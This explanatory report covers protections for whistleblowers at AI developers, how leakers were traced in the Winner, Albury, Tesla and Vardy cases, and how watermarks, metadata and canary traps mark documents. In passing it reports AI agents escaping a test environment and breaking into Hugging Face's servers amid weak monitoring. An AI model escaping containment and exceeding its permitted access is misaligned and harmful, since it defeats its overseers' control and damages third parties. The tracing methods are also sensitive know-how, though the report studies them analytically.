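# Protecting whistleblowers at AI developers when documents and AI outputs can be traced

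## What is at stake when an AI company insider reports a danger?

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A researcher who tells the board that a safety test went badly is one, and so is an engineer who writes to a regulator. A source is anyone who passes information to a journalist, regulator or other outsider, whether or not the law counts them as a whistleblower. Many insiders also rely on an intermediary, meaning a lawyer, support organisation or journalist who stands between them and the final recipient.

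The people best placed to notice a danger at an AI company are often its employees, especially at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (each law on the subject sets its own threshold for the term). In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. The lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing could not slow down without delaying the models' release.

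Those two employees gave their warning inside the company. An outsider who hears a similar warning will want proof, which is mostly in company documents. These can carry hidden marks, and the systems that hold them usually record who opened what, so an insider who shares evidence may also reveal their identity.

### What a reporter may want

Some people who report a danger want anonymity, meaning that nobody knows who they are, not even the person who receives the report. Others are content with confidentiality, meaning that the recipient knows who made the report and has a duty not to reveal it. Others are willing to be named and want only to keep their job, savings and prospects. They need protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits or any other harm that an employer or someone else inflicts on them because they reported.

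Anonymity, confidentiality and protection from retaliation depend on different things and fail in different ways. Anonymity depends mostly on what the report itself reveals, and once lost it cannot be regained. Anonymity also makes it harder for the recipient to ask follow-up questions or judge whether the sender was in a position to know. Confidentiality avoids this problem because the recipient knows who the sender is, but it depends on the recipient's discretion and record-keeping. Protection from retaliation comes largely from law and contract, and usually arrives as a remedy after the harm. It can also conflict with anonymity, because an employee who sues over retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

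### Why AI developers are a special case

Whistleblower law developed mainly to protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from AI company staff, gave this as the reason ordinary protections are insufficient. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues, using the Hugging Face breach as an example, that it is unclear whether US law would have covered an employee who saw the risk beforehand, believed it to be a substantial and specific danger to the public, and told a government body. This is because private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, though newer AI statutes, such as California's, fill part of the gap.

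Thin regulation also makes insiders more important to the authorities. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites an analysis of US Justice Department fraud statistics, which found that whistleblower tips accounted for around 70 percent of the civil money the government recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. But fraud cases involve clear offences and a department to prosecute them. When no statute forbids a danger, a tip may lead to no case, and the most an insider can hope for is that somebody with influence listens.

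The insider may be wrong. Researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent scientists who thought the alarm was overdone. A warning about a future accident is a judgement about probabilities, so it is harder to verify than a report of a forged invoice. Protecting the insider does not require agreeing with the warning.

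Often only a few people know a given fact. Goldman's article is based on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. By his count, about 30 of the company's staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work), and only about 16 remained by August 2024. Usually even fewer people will know the result of a particular test.

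Pay is also at stake, and much of it comes as company equity. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, about six times the inflation-adjusted figure for Google around its stock market debut, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Equity normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, only after a period of service. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic over the dangers of the technology, left after four months, and his shares would have vested at six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even vested shares can be impossible to sell. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 of stock which he could not legally sell until after the company's stock market listing and a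 further waiting period. Until former staff can sell, a scandal that lowers the value of the company's shares costs them money too.

Criticism is still possible. Ho said publicly that the frontier companies were overvalued while a "huge proportion" of his own wealth was in one of them. But the companies seem to see the problem. Fortune (2026) reported ahead of Anthropic's planned listing that the company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

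Finally, the employer controls the evidence. Test results, training records and internal discussions sit on company systems, and outsiders see what the company chooses to release. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that under voluntary self-policing a developer will share only what it wants and hide the rest. All three write as advocates for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI did go somewhat further when it brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But OpenAI still decided whom to let in. An employee who wants to show an outsider something else has to take it from a system that the employer runs and can search afterwards.

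### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

These pressures came to public attention through a dispute about money, not about tracing documents. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. According to the central passage of her report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Piper thought it was likely worth millions of dollars.

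Kokotajlo had resigned that April and refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. By his rough estimate, it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

OpenAI backed down within days of the report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

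How much the leadership had known remained in dispute. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* includes a statement from Sam Altman, the chief executive, that he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity terms, which Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed. The signatures do not prove that the executives had read every clause, but they make ignorance harder to excuse. OpenAI's assurance that it never took back anyone's shares may well be true, but a clause like this can keep people quiet without being enforced. Because those who signed could not mention it, outsiders had no way to count how many people it had silenced.

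Sayidali and colleagues credit the retreat to media coverage and note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Luskin describes a legal complaint that followed, a 2024 letter from whistleblowers to the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. In it, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

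The retreat did not touch ordinary confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo himself was still under the obligations he had accepted when he joined. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the Right to Warn letter, with endorsements from the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

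- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

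The signatories conceded to the companies that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should try it before going public. But the channel had to be "verifiably" anonymous, which requires more than a company's promise. An employee who uses a reporting form on the company's own network has only the company's word that nobody is recording the visit.

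The list of names shows how the signatories judged the risk to themselves. TIME noted that eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

### The anonymity set

The four unnamed OpenAI employees were fairly hard to identify, because the letter contained opinions that anyone on the staff might have held. A person who discloses a specific fact is much easier to identify. The group of people who could have been the source, given what an investigator knows, is called the anonymity set.

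Suppose that 30 people at a company know, from a meeting or from colleagues, that a model failed a safety test, and a newspaper reports the failure. An investigator with no other evidence has an anonymity set of 30. If all 30 are equally likely to be the source, each has a 1 in 30 chance of being the source, or about 3 percent. But the result also appears in a written document, and the company keeps an access log, a record of who opened, searched for, printed or copied a file, and when. The log shows that 6 of the 30 opened the document. If the newspaper printed a figure that appears only in that document, the investigator can set aside the other 24, and the chance for each of the six rises to 1 in 6, or about 17 percent.

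The log helps identify the source because the newspaper printed the figure. If the newspaper had reported only that the model failed, the people who heard about the failure over lunch would still be possible sources.

Suspicion is rarely equal in practice. If one of the six had argued against releasing the model, the investigator might consider that person five times as likely to be the source as each of the others. The critic then has a weight of 5 against a combined weight of 5 for the other five people, which gives a one-half probability that the critic is the source. Someone who raised a concern through the proper internal channel can therefore become the chief suspect when a colleague later goes to the press.

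The calculation also assumes that the real source is in the log, which lists accounts, not people. If the source read the document over a colleague's shoulder or found a printout, they would not appear in the log, and all six suspects would be innocent.

### The ordinary uses of provenance data

Provenance data, such as an access log, is any information that shows where a document or output came from, when it was made, or who made it. Metadata, another kind, is information about a file that is stored with it, such as its author, device and editing times. A watermark is a hidden signal in content that shows which system produced it. A fingerprint is a hidden mark that differs from copy to copy, so it shows whose copy leaked. An investigator sets a canary trap by giving different people different versions of the same information and seeing which version surfaces.

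Companies have good reasons to use these tools. Watermarks can help people recognise AI-generated fake photographs. Logs help protect trade secrets, which even the Right to Warn signatories wanted to keep safe. Espionage is also a concern. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly planting a listening device in a conference room. The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026) reports that the device was in a USB port at the back of a television. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that federal officials allege the employee had been in contact with a Saudi royal, and that the arrest came days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia.

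Whistleblowers also benefit from provenance data. A journalist who receives an unsigned memo has to establish that it is genuine, and intact metadata is some of the best evidence. But the details that authenticate the memo, such as the editing times and the device, can also reveal who sent it.

A log entry looks the same whether the person who opened the file meant to sell it to a foreign government or show it to a regulator. The employer has to infer the motive from other evidence, and may benefit from reaching a particular conclusion. Roughly this dispute arose when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, reportedly after checking their personal phones. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and they deny sharing anything confidential with outsiders.

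## How have sources been identified from the documents they passed on?

Employers rarely explain how they traced a disclosure. Criminal investigators sometimes have to, because an agent who wants a search warrant must swear to the reasons for suspecting someone. Court papers from the American prosecutions of Reality Winner and Terry Albury, both over classified government files, therefore show fairly clearly how investigators got from a published document to a person. There is less evidence from outside government. Accounts of what happened at Tesla conflict, and in an English libel case between two footballers' wives, a judge had to decide whether the target of a canary trap was responsible for the leaks.

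### Reality Winner

In spring 2017 Winner, a 25-year-old former Air Force linguist, was working for a contractor at a US intelligence facility in Georgia. On 5 May the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a Top Secret report about Russian attempts to hack local election officials and an American supplier of voting software. Winner printed the report four days later and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. After her arrest, The Intercept (2017) said it did not know who had sent the report.

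The FBI agent Justin Garrick, in *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017), gave a judge this account of the investigation:

1. On 30 May The Intercept told the NSA that it was preparing a story and gave the agency a copy of the document. The NSA recognised its own report and notified the FBI on 1 June.
2. NSA staff saw that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand.
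3. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report.
4. The NSA examined the desk computers of all six and found that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with The Intercept.
5. Computer records showed that on 9 May Winner had run the searches that led her to the report, and had printed it the same day. It had nothing to do with her job, and she printed no other intelligence report that month.

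Garrick spoke to Winner at her home on 3 June. According to Garrick's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), Winner admitted deliberately finding and printing the report, taking it out of the office and mailing it to The Intercept. Hackett's *Cyber Saturday* (2018) reported that she pleaded guilty a year later, under a deal for 63 months in prison.

Investigators used the e-mails to narrow the suspects from six to one, although the content was trivial. In late March, before the NSA report existed, Winner had written to The Intercept from a personal account, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and The Intercept had replied to confirm a subscription. A colleague who had no intention of leaking could have sent the same message.

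Such a clue is more useful when fewer innocent employees share it. As an invented example, suppose that half of all sources have written to the news outlet before, but only 1 in 20 other employees have. If the six start out equally suspect and only one has written, that person is 19 times as likely to be the source as any one of the others (0.5 × 0.95, divided by 0.5 × 0.05). The chance that this person is the source is then 19 in 24, or about 79 percent. If the podcast were popular and 1 in 5 innocent employees had written in, the chance would be only about 44 percent. In the real case, the search records added to the suspicion, and Winner's admission confirmed that she was the source.

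### The yellow dots

A different explanation soon became popular. The Intercept had published a scan of the printed pages, and readers noticed faint yellow dots on them. Many colour printers add these dots to record the machine's serial number and the time of printing. Robert Graham, who writes the blog Errata Security, decoded the dots and found that the pages were printed on 9 May at 6:20 by a printer with serial number 29535218. CBS News' *NSA's alleged leaker got tripped up by a secret printer feature* gives the time as 6:20 p.m., while The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* gives it as 6:20 a.m.

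CBS News said the dots had "outed" Winner, and Techdirt ran the headline *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker*. A year later, Hackett wrote that the dots "no doubt clinched the case", though he acknowledged that the FBI had not mentioned them in its court filings.

Garrick did not mention the dots in either of his accounts of how investigators found Winner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had deciphered one version of the code in 2005, pointed out the omission at the time and thought it quite possible that the dots had played no role. However, Garrick said he had left out some of what he knew, and The Intercept, in a passage that Snopes quotes, urged readers to be sceptical of the FBI's account of how it found Winner. The dots may therefore have helped investigators without the FBI disclosing it.

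If they did, the dots probably added little. They identify a printer and a time, and linking those to a person requires a print log. Graham assumed that the NSA had a record of who was using the printer. It did have print records, and had already used them to find the six. At most, the time on the pages could have shown which of the six printouts The Intercept had received. That would have been better evidence than e-mails about a podcast, but no public document shows that anyone at the NSA or the FBI looked for it.

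Using a printer that adds no dots, the precaution the popular account suggests, would not have kept Winner's name out of the print log or her e-mails off her computer.

### Terry Albury

Albury, an FBI agent in Minneapolis with 17 years' service, pleaded guilty in April 2018 to two charges under the Espionage Act (The Intercept, 2018). One of the documents he disclosed described how the FBI assesses potential informants. His lawyers said in a statement he had wanted to address "systemic biases" within the bureau (The Intercept, 2018).

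According to search warrant papers described in the Star Tribune's *Justice Dept. charges Minnesota FBI agent for leaking secret document* (2018), The Intercept sent the government freedom of information requests in March 2016 that referred to secret FBI documents. The FBI eventually compared the requests with records of activity on its own systems and found that Albury had opened about half a dozen of the secret documents, besides the one on informants. It later identified 27 government documents that The Intercept had published between April 2016 and February 2017, and found that he had opened more than two-thirds of them.

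Opening files was part of Albury's job, so this was weak evidence by itself. As many as eight of the 27 documents also had no access record tying them to him. The Intercept may have had another source for those, or the records may have been incomplete.

The document on informants, dated August 2011, was more damaging. Investigators noticed that the published copy had a grey highlight across one row of text that was absent from the original. FBI records showed that Albury had cut and pasted from this document and printed the copy a month before The Intercept sent its requests. According to the warrant application, as quoted by the security news site HSToday, the FBI had found no sign that anyone else had both opened the document and cut and pasted from it. A log of who had read the document might have left many suspects, but the FBI's systems also recorded what each reader did with the text,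 which narrowed the suspects to one person.

The rest of the evidence mostly confirmed the suspicion. The FBI said Albury kept copying and printing screenshots and photographed documents with a digital camera at his airport office. Security cameras there filmed him taking photographs three times in the summer of 2017. Investigators also obtained court orders for communications records, according to a filing by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which won access to those orders in 2018. But the Star Tribune's account of the warrant papers includes no message between Albury and The Intercept.

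The affidavit includes a 2015 exchange in which Albury and a colleague discussed reporting an inappropriate e-mail from another member of staff. Albury wrote that he would contact the press if the FBI's Office of Professional Responsibility did not respond. The agent who swore the affidavit conceded that the inappropriate e-mail was unrelated to the leaked documents, but offered the exchange as evidence that Albury had considered going to the media.

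### Tesla's coded e-mail

In 2008 the Silicon Valley blog Valleywag published a letter from a Tesla insider revealing that the carmaker had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later an employee apologised for writing it. In an October 2022 post, which NDTV reproduces, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had found the person by sending e-mails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a pattern that differed for each recipient.

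The Intercept (2022) compared Musk's account with two others. Ashlee Vance wrote in a 2015 biography that Musk had retyped the letter, printed it, and searched the printer logs for a document of about the same size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that the investigation involved taking human fingerprints from a printout near a copier.

The employee's apology is good evidence of who wrote the letter, but it doesn't show how Tesla found out. Musk's version also requires a second leak. Valleywag had published the insider's own letter, so a coded company e-mail could expose the insider only if that e-mail leaked too, and The Intercept describes no such leak in those four days. Musk had a motive for preferring this version, since staff who believe that every e-mail is coded will hesitate to pass one on. Vance's version is more plausible because it requires only that the insider used an office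 printer.

### Vardy v Rooney

Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, noticed that stories from her private Instagram account were reaching The Sun, a British newspaper. She then posted invented stories that only one follower's account could see, and The Sun published similar stories soon afterwards. In October 2019 she announced on Twitter that the leaks came from "Rebekah Vardy's account", and Vardy sued her for libel. Nobody in the case was a whistleblower, but it is useful here because a court heard from witnesses and computer experts and examined whether the trap showed who was responsible for the leaks.

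The trap had identified an account, which more than one person may use. At a preliminary hearing, Rooney argued that her post meant only that there were reasonable grounds to suspect Vardy. Mr Justice Warby (2020), in *Vardy v Rooney*, ruled that it accused Vardy herself of secretly informing The Sun. He accepted, according to the law firm Wiggin, that readers know some celebrities delegate their social media to agents, but he thought they would still naturally blame Vardy. Rooney therefore had to prove the stronger claim.

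Rooney won at trial in 2022, though Vardy probably did not pass on the stories herself. The High Court's summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), records that Mrs Justice Steyn thought it likely that Vardy's agent, Caroline Watt, had given each story to a journalist. The judge found that Vardy had known of this, condoned it and taken an active part.

The judge based that finding on the trap and other evidence taken together, according to 5RB's *Rebekah Vardy v Coleen Rooney*, a case note from the chambers of Rooney's barristers. Watt had access to Vardy's account, had close relationships with journalists at The Sun, and had passed the paper other stories. She and Vardy had also monitored Rooney's posts together. The judge also considered Rooney's belief that she had no reason to suspect her other followers.

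The most direct evidence came from private messages. After Rooney complained publicly that someone she trusted was leaking her stories, Watt told Vardy on WhatsApp, "It was me". But much of the conversation was missing. Watt said she had accidentally dropped her phone into the sea shortly after the court ordered its inspection, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vardy 0 – 1 Rooney* (2022). Steyn concluded that both women had deliberately destroyed their copies of the conversation, and inferred that the lost messages would have helped Rooney. She drew that inference in particular about two stories Rooney had invented and posted as bait, one about choosing a baby's sex and one about a flooded basement, so the judge did not rely on the bait alone.

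### Mistakes by the people who received the documents

The Intercept made the search for Winner easier. It gave the NSA the pages with their creases still visible, so the agency knew to check who had printed the report, not just who had opened it. It also handed them over six days before publishing its story, and Winner had confessed before the story appeared.

On 24 May, according to Garrick, one of its reporters had texted photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew and told him that they had come by mail with an Augusta postmark. Winner lived in Augusta. The contractor told the NSA about the exchange on 1 June. The agency already had a copy by then, so his report may have added little, but the postmark alone could have led investigators to the facility where she worked.

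The reporter needed to check the document. The contractor told him he thought it was fake, and an NSA official later confirmed it was real. Because the package was anonymous, The Intercept could not ask the sender how many people had printed the report or what else might identify her. It could have described the report to the NSA or retyped part of it instead of showing the agency the pages, although officials might have been less willing to confirm a description.

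Opinions differ on how much The Intercept was to blame. In *The grugq on Reality Winner, the Intercept, and OPSEC* (2017), a post on his security blog, Bruce Schneier agreed with a reader's comment that the outlet had blundered but that the main errors were Winner's own. Another reader objected that the outlet's page for sources had boasted of its security experts, so people who trusted it were entitled to expect better. Schneier's view fits the court papers better, because the print records and the podcast e-mails existed before The Intercept opened the envelope, though this does not excuse the outlet for telling an outsider about the postmark.

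In Albury's case, The Intercept made the mistake of asking the government for documents that outsiders were not supposed to know about. The requests showed the FBI which documents The Intercept had probably seen, and by what date. The Intercept did not publish the first of the 27 documents until the following month.

The Sun was more careful in Vardy's case. It successfully resisted demands for its journalists' evidence by relying on the legal protection of sources and on a policy of neither confirming nor denying who they were. But a refusal to comment protects a source only if the publisher gives the same answer about everyone, and the Sun's responses to the witness summonses differed. 5RB reports that the judge treated the differences as a hint that the leaks had come through Watt.

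Careful recipients can still expose a source if investigators seize their equipment. In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant to search the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson while investigating Perez-Lugones, a government contractor. *FBI fights leaks by seizing Washington Post reporter’s phone, laptops, and watch* quotes the FBI's allegation that the contractor had taken screenshots of a classified report, pasted them into a Word document and printed them, much as Albury had done. In the affidavit for the search, the FBI (2026) promised to make every reasonable effort to exclude devices belonging to Natanson's partner, but it made no such promise about her own devices, which may hold messages from people who have nothing to do with the case.

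### When the evidence leads to the wrong person

In the Winner, Albury, Tesla and Vardy cases, a guilty plea, an apology or a judgment supported the identification. Mistaken identifications are harder to find in public records, largely for reasons other than rarity. An employer that blames the wrong person may never discover the error, because the real source has good reason to keep quiet, and the person blamed may never see the evidence.

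Tesla nearly created the conditions for such a mistake. Gawker reported in 2009 that Musk had set another trap, in which each employee's copy of an e-mail had slightly different wording, such as "I am" in one and "I'm" in another. Tesla's general counsel, apparently unaware of the plan, forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Anyone could then have leaked the lawyer's version, and an investigator who relied on the wording would have blamed the lawyer. Because everybody knew he had forwarded the e-mail, the trap was useless. If he had forwarded it to a single colleague who then leaked it, it would have been much harder to notice that the wording pointed to the wrong person.

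Rooney's trap had a similar weakness. Watt could also use Vardy's account, so the trap would have implicated Vardy even if she had known nothing about the leaks. Private messages, and a judge's conclusions about the missing ones, were needed to establish that she was involved. The five NSA employees who printed the Winner report for other reasons faced a comparable risk of wrongful suspicion, because any of them could have subscribed to the podcast.

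The accused is often the person who can best explain such things. Steyn rejected Rooney's alternative defence, that publishing the accusation was in the public interest, partly because Rooney had given Vardy no chance to respond before naming her. That ruling concerns libel and places no duty on an employer that questions its staff in private. Still, an employer that asks a suspect who else uses the account or received the e-mail can catch a mistake before it dismisses the wrong person.

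### Comparing the clues

The table sets out the clues in each case, including some that had little effect on the outcome.

| Type of clue | Winner | Albury | Tesla (2008) | Vardy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark or physical trace | Creases; yellow dots, with no record that investigators used them | Grey highlight on the published copy | Coded spacing (Musk); human fingerprints (press reports) | Invented stories visible to one account |
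| Log | Six people printed the report; searches on 9 May | Files opened, text cut and pasted, copy printed | Printer logs (Vance) | None reported |
| Device | Six desk computers | Office security cameras | None reported | Agent's phone, lost at sea |
| Message | E-mails about a podcast | 2015 e-mail about going to the press | None reported | WhatsApp messages between Vardy and her agent |
| Recipient's mistake | Gave the NSA a copy; revealed the postmark | Referred to secret documents in information requests | None reported | Responded differently to different summonses |
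| What singled out a person | The e-mails, then an admission | The cutting and pasting | Disputed | The trap for the account; messages and other evidence for the people |

Winner's case shows that ordinary records and a harmless e-mail can identify a source without any hidden mark, and Albury's shows that a detailed log can too. The four cases don't show how often each method works, because all of them became public after somebody had been caught. They leave out sources whom nobody traced and employees whom a company dismissed quietly.

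Four correct identifications are also weak evidence of how often investigators are wrong. If investigators were wrong half the time, a random sample of four cases would still contain no errors one time in 16. These four are far from a random sample, since a confession or a judgment is part of what made them well known.

The two cases with detailed warrant papers are also similar in ways that may not apply to a company. Both sources worked on classified systems that kept detailed records, and both gave documents to The Intercept, whose habits may explain some of the similarity.

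## How can a document show which copy it came from?

Investigators found Winner and Albury mainly through records that their employers kept anyway. An employer can also prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a document. Whether this identifies the source depends largely on how they passed the document on. Sending the file preserves almost all kinds of distinguishing marks, while photographing the screen, retyping the text or summarising it removes many of them.

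### File metadata and printer dots

Metadata is the easiest provenance data to read and to lose. An employer could hide a number identifying the recipient in the revision records or embedded objects of a PDF or Word file, and anyone who forwards the file would forward the number too. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) points out that pasting the text into a new document usually leaves such metadata behind. So does photographing the screen, although the photo file has its own metadata, often including the camera model and the time.

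EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read the yellow dots from one family of Xerox printers. The printer repeats a grid of dots, 15 columns wide and 8 rows high, across the page. The dots are hard to see without magnification or blue light. The top row and left column are for catching errors. Each of the other 14 columns has seven positions, which stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, and a reader adds up the values of the positions that contain a dot. Some columns give the date and time, and three or four others give the printer's serial number, two digits per column.

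The serial number on Winner's pages, 29535218, takes up four columns, with the values 29, 53, 52 and 18. The column for 29 has dots at 16, 8, 4 and 1. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a fifth in the top row. An even count means there is an error, and a similar check on the rows shows which dot is wrong.

Other manufacturers use other patterns. Researchers at the Dresden University of Technology examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found some previously unknown patterns, according to the university's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). They also released software that can read and scramble the dots. But a page without yellow dots may still be traceable. EFF obtained documents describing a newer method, which slightly shifts dots that the printer would print anyway.

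### Spaces, letters and page images

Software can also hide marks in the text itself. Raz and colleagues tested three ways to hide an identifier in an existing document, so that confidential files could be detected when somebody uploads them to an AI service. The first replaces ordinary spaces with others that look the same. The second inserts zero-width characters between letters. The third replaces Latin letters such as "a" and "e" with Cyrillic letters that look identical.

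They tested each method on 100 documents. Every identifier survived simulated copying and pasting. The kind of routine clean-up that websites apply destroyed either the unusual spaces or the zero-width characters, depending on what it removed, but not the Cyrillic letters. Converting the text to plain keyboard characters destroyed all three. Retyping should have the same effect, since a typist would use ordinary characters. A photograph should lose these marks too, because it records only how the page looks. Cruder changes, such as the single and double spaces in Musk's account of the Tesla e-mails, can show up in a photograph.

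A company that displays documents only as page images can mark the images. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) tested this on a single picture with 50 recipients. The software splits the picture into patterns of coarser and finer detail and slightly strengthens or weakens 4,096 of them, following a different secret sequence for each recipient. The changes are invisible, but a leaked copy will match one recipient's sequence much better than the others.

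Oda identified the right recipient every time, even after heavy compression, added noise, or shrinking the picture to half size and enlarging it again. With only 50 trials for each kind of damage, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Oda also lists rotation and cropping as weaknesses. A hand-held photograph of a screen usually involves some of both, so these results are weak evidence of whether the mark would survive one.

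### Variations in wording

A document's wording stays the same when someone photographs it or retypes it exactly. Wording therefore suits a canary trap, in which each recipient gets a slightly different version so that a leaked copy can be traced to one of them. Investigators have used canary traps with classified information, according to *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014).

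Suppose a company finds twelve places in a memo where either of two wordings would work, such as "start" or "begin". Each place doubles the number of possible versions, so twelve places give 2¹², or 4,096, versions, which is enough to give each of 4,000 employees a different one.

A newspaper rarely prints a whole memo. If it quotes a passage containing five of the twelve places where the wording varies, the company can distinguish only 2⁵, or 32, groups of staff. About 125 of the 4,000 staff (4,000 divided by 32) will have received the quoted wording.

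That may still be enough when the company has other evidence. If only six people opened the memo, according to an access log, and one of them is the source, each of the other five has a 1 in 32 chance of having received the same five wordings. So there is an 85 percent chance that none of them did and the quotation matches only the source's copy.

The scheme could implicate innocent staff. The company has assigned 4,000 of its 4,096 versions, so almost any combination of the twelve wordings belongs to somebody. If an editor changes "begin" to "start" in an otherwise complete copy, the altered text will almost certainly match another employee's version exactly. *CORE-BREW* (2026) describes the same problem in marks for AI-generated text, where a detector that looks for the nearest valid code can find one even in unmarked text.

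One remedy is to use more variations than are needed to give each employee a unique version. Thirty-two variations give over four billion combinations, and a random combination has less than a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to any of the 4,000 staff. Another remedy is to check only one suspect, already identified by other evidence. An innocent suspect's version has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of matching all twelve wordings, whereas a search through the whole staff nearly always finds a match.

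Oda used a simulation to test how well a longer code survives damage. Each of 50 recipients had a document with 400 two-way choices. One recipient leaked an excerpt containing 40 of them, after rewording that had a 20 percent chance of reversing each choice. The recipient whose version best matched the excerpt was the leaker 94 percent of the time. When the excerpt was half the document, this method identified the leaker every time, even when the rewording reversed 30 percent of the choices.

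The other 6 percent of the short excerpts pointed to an innocent recipient, because the method always selects someone. The error rate grows with the number of suspects. Under the same assumptions, but with 4,000 recipients, the method would identify the right person from the 40 choices only about 60 percent of the time. The simulation also made identification easier in one respect than it would be in practice, because it reversed choices at random, whereas a person who rewords a document may delete a sentence or merge two.

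### Variants written by a language model

Language models can quickly find hundreds of interchangeable wordings, which is slow to do by hand. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to paraphrase text in subtly different styles, one representing 0 and the other 1. The software rewrites a document sentence by sentence, switching between the models to encode a series of 0s and 1s that a third model decodes.

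The difference is hard to notice. When the researchers showed a GPT model ten sentences in each style and asked it to sort new ones, it was right 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The third model read about 96 percent of the digits correctly. If the errors are independent, it would read all the digits of a twelve-digit code correctly only about 58 percent of the time. After another language model had paraphrased the text, accuracy fell to 71 percent per digit, and the chance of reading all twelve correctly fell to less than 2 percent. Running the paraphrasing models five times and keeping the best result raised accuracy above 99 percent per digit on text that had not been altered afterwards.

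Such rewriting also suits some documents better than others. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a study from Meta, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite existing texts to mark them. The marks were easy to detect in books, and the meaning stayed close to the original, but most methods worked poorly on computer code. Code has to keep working after the rewrite, so it leaves less room for variation. A table of test results, which an AI company insider may want to show, probably also leaves less room.

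A company can also have a model write a decoy from scratch. Raz and colleagues did this with GPT-2, an early language model, by letting the secret identifier determine each next word. The identifier survived conversion to plain characters in 98 percent of cases, but it did not survive paraphrasing or the removal of punctuation and capitals. Their method relied on recovering the text almost exactly, whereas Oda's looked for the best match and could tolerate errors.

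### When only a summary gets out

Summarizing a document in new words removes most marks in the wording. The summary still reflects the document's choice of facts, which a company could also vary, for instance by mentioning a particular delay in only some copies.

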